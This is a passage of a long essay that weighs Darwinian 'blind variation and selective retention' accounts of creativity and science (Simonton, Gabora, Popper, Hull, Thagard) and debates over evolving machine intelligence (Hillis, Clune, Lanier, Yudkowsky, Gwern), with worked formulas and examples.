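The claim that people now search blindly makes predictions, and some of them fail. Kenneth Bowers and colleagues reported experiments in 1990 in which people saw a series of clue words loosely related to one hidden word and guessed after each clue. Their guesses got closer to the answer before they thought they had it. In another task, people saw two sets of three words, and only one set had a word associated with all three. They picked that set more often than chance, even when they couldn't name the associated word. People can evidently have some idea of where a solution lies before they find it.

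Computer models of discovery raise the same problem. Simonton's lecture slides, *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation (and Selective Retention)* (2015), give BACON as an example of blind search. This program, by Herbert Simon and colleagues, rediscovered Johannes Kepler's law that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. The slides list several failed formulas before the right one, but BACON used each failure to choose its next formula.

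Suppose one planet has a distance (D) of 1 and a period (P) of 1, and another has a distance of 4 and a period of 8. Distance and period rise together, so BACON computes their ratio, D/P, which falls from 1 to 0.5. Since D rises while D/P falls, it multiplies them and gets D²/P, which rises from 1 to 2. D²/P also rises while D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is 1 for both planets. BACON needed only three formulas because it used the results of each failed formula to choose the next one, which Campbell's condition about errors forbids.

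### Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*

In a study published in 2007, Simonton looked for blindness in Pablo Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, his 1937 mural about the bombing of a Basque town. Picasso had numbered and dated 45 sketches. Simonton separated the figures in them, such as the horse and the mother with her dead child, which gave 79 images. Judges put the images in the order that best showed progress towards the finished painting, and Simonton compared this with the order in which Picasso drew them.

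*Why the Creative Process is Not Darwinian* (Gabora, 2007) reports that there were only five judges, including Simonton. Their agreement was high, at .85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But if that figure describes the five orderings combined, any two judges agreed only moderately on average, with a correlation of about .53.

Picasso's images did not come steadily closer to the painting. He dropped some ideas, including one in which the mother carries her child up a ladder, and returned to others that he had left. This pattern may be common in creative work. When artists and non-artists rated 20 drawings at several unfinished stages, quality rose less steeply in the drawings that ended up most creative.

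Simonton took the backtracking as a sign that Picasso couldn't tell which sketches were leading to the finished work. He calls a variant sighted if the artist is more likely to produce it because it is better. If Picasso had known what was better, he should have moved steadily forwards. According to the slides, every step away from the goal also makes it more likely that the steps towards it were lucky guesses.

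That last inference is hasty. An artist whose judgement is right 70 percent of the time would still take about 13 wrong steps out of 44. Backtracking shows that Picasso's foresight was imperfect, but Campbell's definition requires the order of the sketches to be unrelated to their quality. A better test would be to shuffle the images thousands of times and check whether the real sequence made more progress than the shuffled ones.

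The measure of progress also depends on hindsight. The judges compared each image with the finished painting, so an idea that Picasso liked but dropped for the sake of the whole composition counts as a step backwards. The composition changed much less than the figures did. Picasso's first sketch already has the bull, the horse and a woman holding out a lamp, and an etching he made two years earlier has a bull-headed man, a wounded horse and a girl with a candle. He was choosing among variations on a scene he had largely worked out before.

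### Reworking one idea instead of choosing among many

Liane Gabora, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, raised practical objections to the study. Simonton had asked her to order the images, and she gave the job to her students, who took well over an hour and, in her view, were keen to finish. Simonton did not use their results because they arrived late and the students had worked as a group. Tired judges might produce an irregular order by accident, but they would also disagree with one another, so the agreement among Simonton's five judges partly answers the objection about fatigue. It does not address her other objection, that Picasso could seem to backtrack when he had only moved to another part of the painting.

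Gabora's main objection is that even perfect evidence of backtracking would not show selection. A genetic algorithm that always keeps its best candidate never backtracks, though it works entirely by variation and selection, while a person developing a single idea may backtrack often. In *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (2011), she correctly adds that living things have many ways of limiting sudden change, including enzymes that proofread DNA. Picasso's sketches bear on how well he could predict his own success, but not on whether his ideas formed a population that evolved.

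Gabora thinks creative people "hone" ideas, reworking one at a time as their understanding of the task changes. Drawing the mother on the ladder may have taught Picasso something that he used in the next sketch, so it may have advanced his thinking even though it looks like a detour. In her own example, a designer stuck on a new kind of chair goes home and throws beanbags to his baby. The next day he looks at the same drawing and realises that a big enough beanbag would fit a whole body as a small one fits a hand. He has reworked one chair rather than chosen between two, so the whole improvement is in the transmission term, as it was with the engineer who thickened the beam.

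Simonton replied that a new sketch need not replace an old one, since the artist can keep both and choose between them later. Gabora answers that each sketch changes the standard by which the artist judges the next, so the artist never judges two by the same standard. This goes too far. If Picasso laid three horses side by side and picked one, he judged all three by whatever standard he held at that moment. Standards also shift in nature, as Gabora acknowledges. But such a choice explains only why he kept that horse. To explain why the third horse was better than the first, we have to look at what he learned between them.

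Gabora also holds that natural selection cannot apply where ideas pass on acquired changes or where people favour good ideas from the start. The Price equation shows that it can, since selection and directed change can both contribute to the same improvement. She puts the point better in a short comment, *Why Blind-Variation Selective-Retention is an Inappropriate Explanatory Framework for Creativity* (Gabora, 2010), where she argues that the more a thinker's memory and expertise favour good ideas, the less is left for selection to explain.

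She proposes instead that creative minds generate few possibilities, but do so intelligently. Memory makes this feasible because one thing can remind us of another that shares its features, even if nobody has connected them before. It is an open question how few possibilities creative minds generate. The physicist Michael Faraday wrote that even in the most successful cases, fewer than a tenth of an investigator's suggestions and hopes work out, which suggests a good deal of selection.

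### A measure of blindness

Simonton eventually stopped calling creativity Darwinian. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) says that he made unwarranted changes to Campbell's theory by using that label and by treating "blind" as "random". Alexander Bain had published a similar theory in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*, so the idea does not depend on Darwin's. Darwin bought Bain's book on a friend's advice while writing the *Origin*, but never read it.

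The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner had argued that blindness doesn't come in degrees. On her view, variation is blind only if nothing at all directs it towards success, and any guidance makes it directed. Simonton replied that people with poor eyesight can be more or less blind, and proposed a measure. It describes an idea by three numbers from 0 to 1:

- p is the probability that the idea comes to the person at the outset.
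- u is how useful it turns out to be.
- v is how much the person knew about its usefulness before trying it.

From these he calculates how sighted, blind and creative the idea is:

sightedness s = p × u × v

blindness b = 1 − s

creativity c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

An idea is therefore creative if it is unlikely to occur to that person, works, and comes as a surprise. In a classic experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Many used an extension cord, an obvious solution with a high p and a high v. Few thought of tying pliers to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum, which worked just as well but had a low p and a low v.

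Solving the equation x² + 4x + 5 = 0 is a routine problem. A mathematician uses the quadratic formula at once and knows that it will work, so p, u and v are all 1. The idea has a sightedness of 1 and a creativity of 0, even though the answers, −2 + i and −2 − i, involve the square root of −1.

In an example of an exploratory problem, a palaeontologist looks for early human fossils at one of five equally promising sites, without any information about which sites have them. Then p is 0.2 and v is 0. If the chosen site has fossils, u is 1, the blindness is 1 and the creativity is 0.8.

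Simonton puts James Watson's search for the structure of DNA between these extremes. Each of the four bases, the chemical letters of DNA, might pair with itself or with one of the other three, which gives four possible arrangements. Watson knew that one of them had to work, so v was about 0.25 for each. The table is based on the assumption that he was equally likely to start with any of them.

| Idea | p | u | v | Blindness | Creativity |
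|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the quadratic formula | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Watson's correct pairing | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Digging at a site that has fossils | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Digging at a site that has none | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explaining fire by phlogiston today | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows a flaw in the formula. Phlogiston was a substance that burning materials supposedly released, and modern chemists ignore it because they know it doesn't exist. Yet the formula counts the idea as completely blind, because a usefulness of 0 always makes sightedness 0. Simonton now prefers to define blindness by v alone, which corrects this.

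Watson's case shows how much the result depends on what a person knows. At first he tried to pair each base with itself. The chemist Jerry Donohue then told him that textbooks showed the wrong shapes for some bases. Watson cut out cardboard models with the right shapes, moved them around, and found that A with T made a pair of the same shape as G with C. This last step was trial and error among a few possibilities, but it could succeed only because Donohue had corrected the shapes. Erwin Chargaff had also found that DNA contains equal amounts of A and T, and of G and C. In Simonton's account, Watson didn't use this clue, though it would have made his search far more sighted. To put a number on v, a historian would have to know exactly what Watson was thinking.

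### A theory that is true by definition

A more serious problem with the measure is that it makes creative ideas blind by definition, since creativity includes the factor 1 − v and an idea is blind when v is low. Cziko had the same problem with "emergent" knowledge. Simonton sees the danger, but thinks the theory has more content than "all bachelors are unmarried men". At high sightedness all ideas are uncreative, while at low sightedness they range from worthless to brilliant, so the points on a graph of creativity against sightedness should fill a rough triangle. A simulation with 10,000 random combinations of p, u and v produced that shape.

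The shape follows from the formulas, however. Whatever the three numbers are,

√s + √c ≤ 1

because √(pv) + √((1 − p)(1 − v)) can never exceed 1, and u can only make both terms smaller. An idea with a sightedness of 0.25 can therefore have a creativity of at most 0.25, a case that Simonton himself works out. Nobody needs to study any creative people to discover this.

Simonton also shows that leaving v out of both formulas doesn't remove the conflict, since creativity still falls as p rises. That makes the definition of creativity look doubtful. If a composer immediately thinks of a melody that nobody else would have found, p is 1 and creativity is therefore 0.

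Simonton says the theory would be false as an account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try. To test this, he recommends a large, representative sample of well-documented cases, since any single case might be unusual. Drafts and notebooks are better evidence than memories. Samuel Taylor Coleridge claimed to have composed "Kubla Khan" whole in an opium dream, but surviving evidence contradicts him. Elizabeth Bishop left more than a dozen heavily corrected drafts of her 19-line poem "One Art".

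Even that test can't separate blind guesses from good but fallible ones, because both often fail. Asking people to bet on each of their ideas before trying it would be more informative. If the bets did no better than chance, the ideas would be blind in something like Campbell's sense. If the bets did better, the size of the advantage would show how much foresight people had.

### Popper's conjectures and refutations

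Karl Popper's account of science depends much less on blindness. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white. Popper concluded that scientists don't derive theories from observations, but start with a problem, guess at a solution, and try to refute it. Whatever survives raises new problems. He compared this process to natural selection among hypotheses. Popper strongly endorsed Campbell's extension of the idea to all knowledge, though he noted that guesses are not altogether blind to the problem, which often limits the range they are drawn from.

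*Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) illustrates Popper's view with the orbit of Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the sun shifts about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Isaac Newton's theory predicts. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier guessed that an unseen planet was responsible, but nobody could find it. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the shift. It also predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and Arthur Eddington's observations during the 1919 eclipse favoured Einstein's theory over Newton's.

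Selection clearly matters here, and Einstein himself rejected some variants of his theory. In 1913 an early version gave only 18 seconds of arc per century for the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. He later abandoned it, partly for other reasons, and his equations of November 1915 gave 43, close to the observed value. But he also required his equations to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and to be consistent with the conservation of energy, which eliminated nearly every possible equation before he tested any. Even if a Popperian counts those requirements as part of selection, they explain why Einstein needed a handful of theories rather than millions.

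### Hull's lineages of theories

Popper did not make clear what it means for one theory to descend from another. The philosopher of biology David Hull proposed an answer in *Science as a Process* (1988). He distinguished replicators, which pass on their structure, from interactors, which deal with their surroundings as a unit and so affect which replicators get copied. In a rabbit population, the genes are replicators and the rabbits are interactors. In science, the replicators are ideas, methods and beliefs about which problems matter, and the main interactors are scientists. Scientists want others to use their work and credit them for it, so they have reason to build on earlier results and to check the ones they depend on.

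Hull treats a theory as a lineage held together by descent, like a species. So two people who independently arrive at identical theories start separate lineages, while Darwinians who learned from one another belong to the same lineage even if they disagree about nearly everything. In this account, ideas do have copies that inherit. A student learns a theory from a teacher, a paper repeats and alters an earlier one, and some versions leave many more descendants than others.

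The account works better for a scientific community than for a single mind. Hull and two colleagues later proposed a general definition of selection, covering biology, immunology and behaviour, that requires repeated cycles of replication. *Creativity as cognitive selection* (Simonton, 2001) considered how Campbell's model could fit that definition. Picasso's horses are difficult to fit because they came one after another. According to Gabora, the philosopher Samir Okasha objected that when states follow one another in time, whether one is "selected" depends on where someone chooses to divide the sequence.

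An idea can also come from many earlier ones. Darwin's theory drew on Thomas Malthus's essay on population, Charles Lyell's geology and the work of pigeon breeders, among other sources. Hull's lineages are a good way for historians to trace these influences, but they don't explain how Darwin combined them.

### Thagard's case against evolutionary theories of science

Paul Thagard had already criticized the comparison with evolution in a 1980 paper, "Against Evolutionary Epistemology", arguing that theories differ from genes in how they arise, are selected and spread.

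On the first point, scientists form hypotheses to explain something. Thagard called this abduction, reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would account for it. He and the psychologist Keith Holyoak later built it into a program called PI. To explain why sound spreads and reflects, the program searched its stored knowledge for other things that do both, found water waves, and formed the hypothesis that sound is a wave. This process is unlike mutation, which occurs regardless of what the organism needs.

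The thief at the cash machine has a clear purpose but still guesses blindly, so purpose alone doesn't refute Campbell. Thagard's argument succeeds because searching for an explanation makes good hypotheses more likely. PI, for example, never had to evaluate absurd hypotheses about sound, although it did rely on concepts that its programmers had supplied.

Thagard's second argument is that scientists choose theories by explicit standards, such as how much a theory explains and how simple it is, whereas natural selection involves no such standards. This is true, but deliberate choice can still be a form of selection. Pigeon breeders also choose deliberately, and Darwin used their work to introduce natural selection. The difference matters more for progress, because organisms adapt to whatever conditions they live in, while scientists try to keep standards that favour true theories everywhere.

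The third difference is in transmission. A gene usually spreads through the births and deaths of its carriers over many generations, but a published theory can reach a whole profession within months, and people can change their minds. The physicist Max Planck suggested that new theories win mainly because their opponents die. In 1978, Hull and two colleagues tested this using British scientists' response to Darwin and found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted evolution. Ideas that spread this way can still undergo selection, as bacterial genes do when they pass between unrelated cells. But scientists often improve a theory as they adopt it, so part of its progress comes from transmission itself.

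### Extending Popper and Campbell to machine learning

Nielson and Elton apply the theory to machine learning, which textbooks usually describe as induction from data. They think variation and selection is a better description. In their version, a process starts with a problem, produces one or more possible solutions, measures them, and tends over time to keep the better ones. The variants don't have to be random or even blind, or inherit anything. One of Campbell's examples fits this description. When a single-celled paramecium meets an obstacle, it tries different directions until it can move.

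By this definition, every search algorithm is Darwinian, including chess programs that examine possible moves and route planners that compare paths. That makes the theory very general but removes most of its content. If variants can come from any source, including an expert who already has a good idea of the answer, "variation and selection" means little more than generating candidates and testing them.

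Even so, Nielson and Elton find exceptions. A naive Bayes classifier can sort email by counting how often each word has appeared in spam and in genuine messages, then combining the frequencies in a fixed formula. It learns from data without trying alternative solutions. Another exception is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A computer can do this by trying one line after another, but a set of formulas called the normal equations gives the best line directly.

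Suppose weights of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms stretch a spring by 2, 4 and 7 centimetres. If the line has to pass through zero, its best slope is:

(1 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 7) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 31/14 ≈ 2.2 centimetres per kilogram

"Best" here means that the line has the smallest total squared error. The calculation finds it without considering any other slope.

Nielson and Elton conclude that Campbell may have been wrong to treat variation and selection as the only source of new knowledge. They add that the exceptions tend to be less useful. The normal equations become impractical for large problems, and naive Bayes misclassifies nearly 20 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 0.21 percent for a deep learning model. They also argue that people find a suitable statistical model by trial and error, even when the model learns by a fixed formula. This repeats Campbell's first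 answer and has the same limitation. Whoever chose a straight line for the spring may well have tried some curves first, but they could then calculate the slope of 2.2 without trying any others.

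## The case against taking evolution as the model for machine intelligence

Someone could try to evolve a thinking machine without believing that thought itself is Darwinian. They could accept that people often reason their way to a solution and still hope that random mutation and selection, run for long enough on a fast computer, would produce a program that reasons too, since natural selection has already produced brains that do.

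### The only method known to have worked

Hillis explains in *Close to the Singularity* (1995) why he gave up on engineering a mind piece by piece. He had co-founded a company in 1983 to build computers with thousands of processors working at once, and hoped that one of these computers would eventually think. An engineering project would give vision to one team and grammar to another. The vision team would split its work into parts such as depth and colour, and the splitting would continue until tens of thousands of people were building parts that had to fit together. Hillis doubted that the brain divides up so neatly. He thought engineering could succeed in principle but would take 300 years, and he wanted to finish in his lifetime.

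Hillis used a genetic algorithm to breed programs that put words in alphabetical order. He started with a huge number of random sequences of instructions and bred each new generation from the best tenth. Each generation took a few milliseconds. The final program sorted perfectly, but Hillis could not work out how. In a related experiment, he let the test lists evolve too, and the lists that the most sorters failed to order multiplied. The best sorter needed 61 comparisons to order 16 numbers, one more than the best human design. In a later interview, Hillis still thought that this kind of arms race between programs and tests could produce an intelligence.

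Sorting is unusually well suited to evolution. A computer can score each attempt quickly and exactly, and because a list can be partly in order, evolution can keep partial successes. Nobody has a test of general intelligence with both properties.

Clune (2019) makes a more careful case in *AI-GAs*. He lists dozens of components that a general AI might need, such as memory, attention and curiosity, and points out that someone would have to invent the right version of each and then make them all work together. He proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would discover the components itself. It would learn the network's structure and how the network learns, and invent its training environments.

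Clune gives two main reasons. The first is that learned solutions keep replacing hand-designed ones. Programmers first tried to write vision systems by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 they let the program learn everything. The second is that this is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution produced the human mind. Clune admits that evolution used unfathomable amounts of computation and nobody yet knows how to get the same result with much less.

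Evolution's success proves that the method can work, but not that it is practical. It is also weak evidence of how much luck was involved, since people can only ask the question on a planet where evolution succeeded. The history of vision systems supports learning more than it supports evolution. An evolutionary search found the structure of one record-breaking network, but the networks learned by gradient descent, which calculates how to change each connection.

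The people who built the language models of the 2020s designed a fairly simple network and trained it on an enormous amount of text. They followed neither of the routes that Hillis considered, which were to engineer separate modules for grammar and reasoning or to evolve a system from random programs.

### Lanier's objection

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, treats enthusiasm for evolution as part of a creed among his fellow technologists that he calls "cybernetic totalism". Its followers believe, among other things, that people are nothing more than patterns of information, that computers will soon overtake them, perhaps around 2020, and that something like Darwin's theory is the best description of all creativity and culture. Lanier thinks this last belief fills a gap in the creed. Nobody knows how to write the software that superintelligent machines need, so believers expect it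 to evolve by itself. He calls this intellectual laziness, a retreat from trying to understand the problem.

Lanier also doubts that thinking works by competition among random ideas in the brain. Evolution, he writes, is "brilliant at optimizing, but stupid at strategizing". It produced marvellous feet, fins and claws, but not the wheel, which people invented. One reply is that people invent by a similar process, and that hands can reach different inventions from DNA. Lanier finds this premature. The brain may do something in rational thought that arose through evolution but that evolution doesn't explain. That possibility is compatible with the moderate version of universal Darwinism.

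The wheel is a poor example, however. *E. coli* swims by spinning long filaments, each driven by a rotary motor. A large animal with wheels would have to get blood and nerves across a freely turning joint, and the wheels would be useless on rough ground. The Incas built an excellent road network but had no wheeled vehicles, so a lack of wheels doesn't show an inability to plan.

Lanier's practical objection is stronger. After more than a decade of work on evolving software, he saw some impressive isolated results from programs that relied on random mutation, but nothing that made software better in general. He also dismissed all of AI as an intellectual mistake. That view has aged badly, but his doubts about evolution don't depend on it.

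Daniel Dennett, one of the essay's targets, told Lanier to "Grow up and do some real criticism", according to Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*. The remark is rude but partly fair, because Lanier asks whether evolution can explain reasoning but doesn't specify what evolution can't do.

### Changes that depend on one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now best known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, but in the early 2000s he wanted to build AI himself. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he argues that evolution has no foresight, so it can build a complex organ only if every step is useful at the time.

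Suppose an eye needs five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each is present in 20 percent of the population. The chance that an individual has all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3,125. A lens gene is therefore hardly ever useful, and selection barely favours it. If the other four genes were universal, the lens gene would help everyone who had it. So one part has to become nearly universal before evolution can build on it.

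A human designer can plan several parts that are useless on their own and install them together. Yudkowsky concludes that AI need not repeat the history of the brain. Our ancestors had very complex brains long before they had general intelligence, because each part had to be useful in some other way. A designer could start with a crude but complete mind and improve it. Evolution is therefore "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template".

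Yudkowsky's essay *The Wonder of Evolution* (2007) explains how evolution produces parts that can't work without each other. A gene A is useful by itself and spreads. Then a gene B that is useful only with A spreads, followed by a new version of A that depends on B. In today's cells, DNA is useless without the machinery that reads it and makes proteins, and that machinery is useless without DNA. RNA probably came before both, since it can store information and do chemical work, though it does each less well. Yudkowsky marvels that such a process designs anything at all. He thinks a person who copied evolution would be like a modern bacterium copying the chemistry of the first replicator.

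The argument is right about mutations in separate genes, but past selection can link traits so that one mutation changes them together, as in Watson's account of matching legs. Foresight has also turned out to be less useful for building minds than Yudkowsky expected. He thought AI would need many specialised parts that people had designed to work together, and he criticised colleagues for seeking one simple principle. Language models depend much more on a simple method and a lot of computation than on such parts. Clune cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that methods of this kind usually work best in the long run. So an inefficient method can still be the right one if computation is cheap enough.

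### How quickly a useful mutation spreads

Another of Yudkowsky's 2007 essays, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, quantifies evolution's inefficiency. For example, most mutations that give their carriers 3 percent more children than everyone else still disappear, because their first few carriers happen to leave no descendants.

Let π be the chance that a new mutation escapes this fate. It dies out only if the line of every child who inherits it dies out. If the number of these children follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 + s, then

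1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π)

For small values, −ln(1 − π) is about π + π²/2, and solving for π gives

chance of spreading ≈ 2s

A mutation with a large advantage, such as 3 percent, therefore has about a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population of any size.

Size does affect how long a successful mutation takes. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s in each generation. In a population of N, it has to rise from about 1/N, when there is one carrier, to about N, when there is one non-carrier. That is a growth of N², so

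generations to spread ≈ 2 ln(N)/s

| Advantage | Population | Chance of spreading | Generations to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100,000 | 6% | 768 |
| 3% | 500,000 | 6% | 875 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 2% | 2,763 |

A mutation that fails to spread can occur again, but not soon. At one error per 100 million DNA letters per generation, a population of a million gets a particular mutation about once every hundred generations. If it has a 6 percent chance of spreading each time, the one that succeeds appears after about 1,700 generations on average and takes about 920 more to spread. In humans, changing one letter this way would take roughly 65,000 years.

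Evolution is even slower when one gene's benefit depends on another. Suppose gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to individuals with gene A. While 1 percent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent. Once everyone has A, the chance is 10 percent. B will therefore probably not spread until A is common, and any gene that depends on B will take longer still. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a programmer who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and post it on the internet.

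Natural populations evolve a little faster than this suggests. Many useful mutations can spread at the same time, and sex combines them in the same individuals. Selection also often starts with variants that are already fairly common. By the same reasoning, a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes about 306 generations to go from 1 percent of a population to 99 percent.

The formulas apply even less to evolution in a computer. A programmer can prevent the best candidate from being lost by accident and copy it as often as they like. In a scheme like Hillis's, where a tenth survive and each leaves ten offspring, a program that stays in the top tenth can go from one copy to 100,000 in five generations, if its offspring keep what made it good. Even 768 generations would take Hillis's sorters only a few seconds, but they would take over two years if each generation took a day to test, which is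 more realistic for candidate minds. The remaining disadvantage, from Yudkowsky's 2002 argument, is that a faster computer helps much less when success needs a hundred changes that are useless separately, because each extra change multiplies the number of combinations to try.

### Whether companies evolve

Perry Metzger, a software engineer, argued that evolution could no more stop than gravity could. He thought that selection was bound to continue wherever resources were limited and competitors could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky's essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) replies that the important question is how much selection there is, and uses the Price equation to answer it. For selection to produce complex adaptations, he requires all of the following:

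- Things replicate.
- They differ substantially in their characteristics.
- They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
- The same characteristics go on being linked to more reproduction.
- Descendants inherit those characteristics accurately over many generations.
- New individuals frequently make up a significant share of the breeding population.
- All of this continues for many generations.

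Companies compete, fail and sometimes spin off new companies, but a spin-off may not be much like its parent, because much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied. Suppose a spin-off keeps half of whatever made its parent better than an ordinary company, and each generation of selection adds one point of efficiency before the next spin-offs form. The advantage that spin-offs inherit is then 0.5 points in the first generation, 0.75 in the second and 0.875 in the third, and it never reaches 1. If spin-offs kept 90 percent, it could approach 9. DNA is copied so accurately that gains can accumulate for thousands of generations.

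Without inheritance, selection only filters what already exists. Stars that burn longer are more likely to be in the sky tonight, but they don't make later stars burn longer, so we shouldn't expect stars to contain clever mechanisms for saving fuel. Yudkowsky measures the contribution of selection in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. If half of all companies failed in each generation, ten generations would supply ten bits, enough to pick one design out of 1,024. A complex business plan takes hundreds of bits to specify, and people supply nearly all of them by thinking.

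The essay states the Price equation in its simplest form, with only the covariance term, and mentions the rest of the equation as a correction. That correction matters most for companies, which can lose what selection gained when they form spin-offs and can improve without selection when someone has a good idea.

The essay applies the same test to Drexler's self-copying molecular machines. Their designers could encrypt the instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles everything, which leaves almost no heritable variation. An assembly error might still pass from machine to machine, but if it only reduced the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, selection for it would be extremely weak. A commenter replied that one step of selection could be enough for a disaster. If one machine lost the circuit that stops it from copying itself, its descendants would multiply without limit,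 without needing any new complex structure. This is a good objection to anyone who treats the seven conditions as a guarantee of safety, but Yudkowsky offers them only as conditions for complex adaptation.

Another commenter argued that companies copy each other's successful ideas, so ideas can spread without any company reproducing. Ideas do spread this way, but surprisingly slowly. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a factory near the top in productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, asks why the best-run company of fifty years ago hasn't filled every industry with its descendants. Gwern answers, as Yudkowsky does, that companies vary and undergo selection but can't replicate.

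### Cultures that copy badly

Researchers on cultural evolution have shown that accurate copying is less essential than this argument suggests. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used the Price equation to model a group in which everyone tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners fall short, typically by an amount α. Their results also vary, by an amount that depends on β, and a few lucky learners end up better than the person they copied. With one convenient assumption about the distribution of these results, the group's average skill changes in each generation by

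−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners. If α is 7 and β is 1, a group of 100 loses about 1.8 points of skill per generation, while a group of 1,000 gains about 0.5. Everyone copies just as badly in both, but the larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional for the next generation to copy. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost some technologies after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Other researchers dispute that history, but the mathematics still answers the claim that inaccurate copying prevents improvement from accumulating. People can choose whom to copy, whereas a spin-off can't choose its parent.

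LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016) describes a related theory by Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna that innovation depends heavily on how large and well connected a society is. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at the idea of natural selection after reading the same books and travelling to similar islands.

An experiment published in 2019 by Maxime Derex and colleagues suggests that people can improve a technology without understanding it. They gave chains of five people a wheel with movable weights on its spokes and asked them to make it roll down a track faster. Each person could see the previous person's last attempts. The wheels became faster along the chain, although people at the end understood the physics no better than those at the start. But the task gave everyone an immediate and accurate score, and small adjustments could bring small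 gains.

Much of culture lacks such feedback. Gwern points out that a bad harvest is obvious and has an identifiable cause, so traditional farming unsurprisingly works fairly well. Traditional medicine is much less reliable, since many patients recover anyway and others feel better because they expect to. Competition between cultures corrects few of these errors, because cultures rarely die out, and seldom because of a particular remedy. Henrich himself gives examples of harmful practices that spread. The models show that cultures can accumulate improvements despite poor copying, but whether they do depends largely on whether people can tell what works.

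### Selection as a check on faster learners

Gwern still sees a use for selection. A company that learned only from whether it went bankrupt would get one bit of information about millions of decisions, and couldn't tell which of them had caused the failure. So companies use faster guides, such as sales figures and forecasts. These can be wrong, and managers may improve the figures without improving the business. Bankruptcy is slow and crude, but it eventually removes companies whose figures no longer reflect how the business is doing. Gwern finds the same two levels in animals, where brains learn quickly from pleasure and pain while natural selection slowly shapes what feels pleasant or painful.

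A team at DeepMind used this arrangement to train 30 programs to play capture-the-flag in the video game *Quake*. The goal was to win, but a single win or loss gives little information about the thousands of actions in a game, so each program learned from more frequent rewards for events such as picking up a flag. These rewards could have misled it, since a player can collect points and still lose. A second process selected among the programs by whether they won. It replaced weak players with copies of stronger ones and mutated the values the copies gave to different events. The copies also inherited what the stronger players had learned, so the process was Lamarckian as well as selective.

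Yudkowsky's objections have little force against this design, because selection only had to adjust the rewards when the faster process was learning the wrong thing, not invent a good player. But this worked because programs can be copied perfectly and the team could run as many matches as it needed. Bankruptcy is a weaker check, because a failed company's rivals don't inherit from the successful ones. Gwern expects it to hold companies to a minimum standard and perhaps bring modest improvement. It can also be slow to eliminate large companies, which Gwern says may survive through monopoly or friendly regulation. In any such system, selection corrects only the errors that affect its criterion, so bankruptcy won't stop a profitable company from polluting a river if nobody charges it for the damage.

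### Intelligence as evolution under another name

A post on the forum LessWrong, *There is nothing like "intelligence", only an evolution is going on*, rejects the contrast between evolution and design. It endorses *Infinite Stupidity*, a talk by the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel (2011). Pagel argues that social learning sorts ideas as natural selection sorts genes, because people copy whatever seems to work best. Since most of us wouldn't know how to make a spear fly better, he suggests that the brain may generate ideas almost at random and test them unconsciously. He adds that random exploration may be the best strategy when nobody knows what lies ahead.

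Pagel's spear example supports his argument less than he thinks, because someone who has no idea how to improve a spear still knows not to blunt the point or tie a rock to the end, and that rules out most of the possible changes. In a later article quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, Pagel rightly says that new technology nearly always builds on earlier technology in small steps, but an engineer can calculate a small step as well as a large one.

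Several readers objected that people don't design computers by rearranging transistors at random. A defender replied that his evolutionary program, which used only the rule that the circles must not overlap, held many of the records for packing circles into the smallest possible square. A critic called this a special case in which people had run out of better ideas, and pointed out that people had written large programs such as the Linux operating system. Both examples are sound. Any arrangement of circles can be scored exactly, and nudging one circle usually leaves the rest intact, whereas a random change to an operating system is likely to break it.

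A programmer in the same discussion described a process between these extremes. He sketched the known solutions on a whiteboard, adapted one, and asked colleagues or did research when he got stuck. New ideas came rarely, and he couldn't say where they came from. Some may have been close to random, but he already had a model of the problem and could test them against it without running any code.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essays made a related argument, that human design is just evolution taking a short cut, because evolution produced the designers. One said that evolution had therefore built his computer, and another replied that by the same reasoning the Big Bang had built evolution. Like Nielson and Elton's definition, this use of "evolution" is too broad to help someone building an AI.

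### Evolutionary stories about AI

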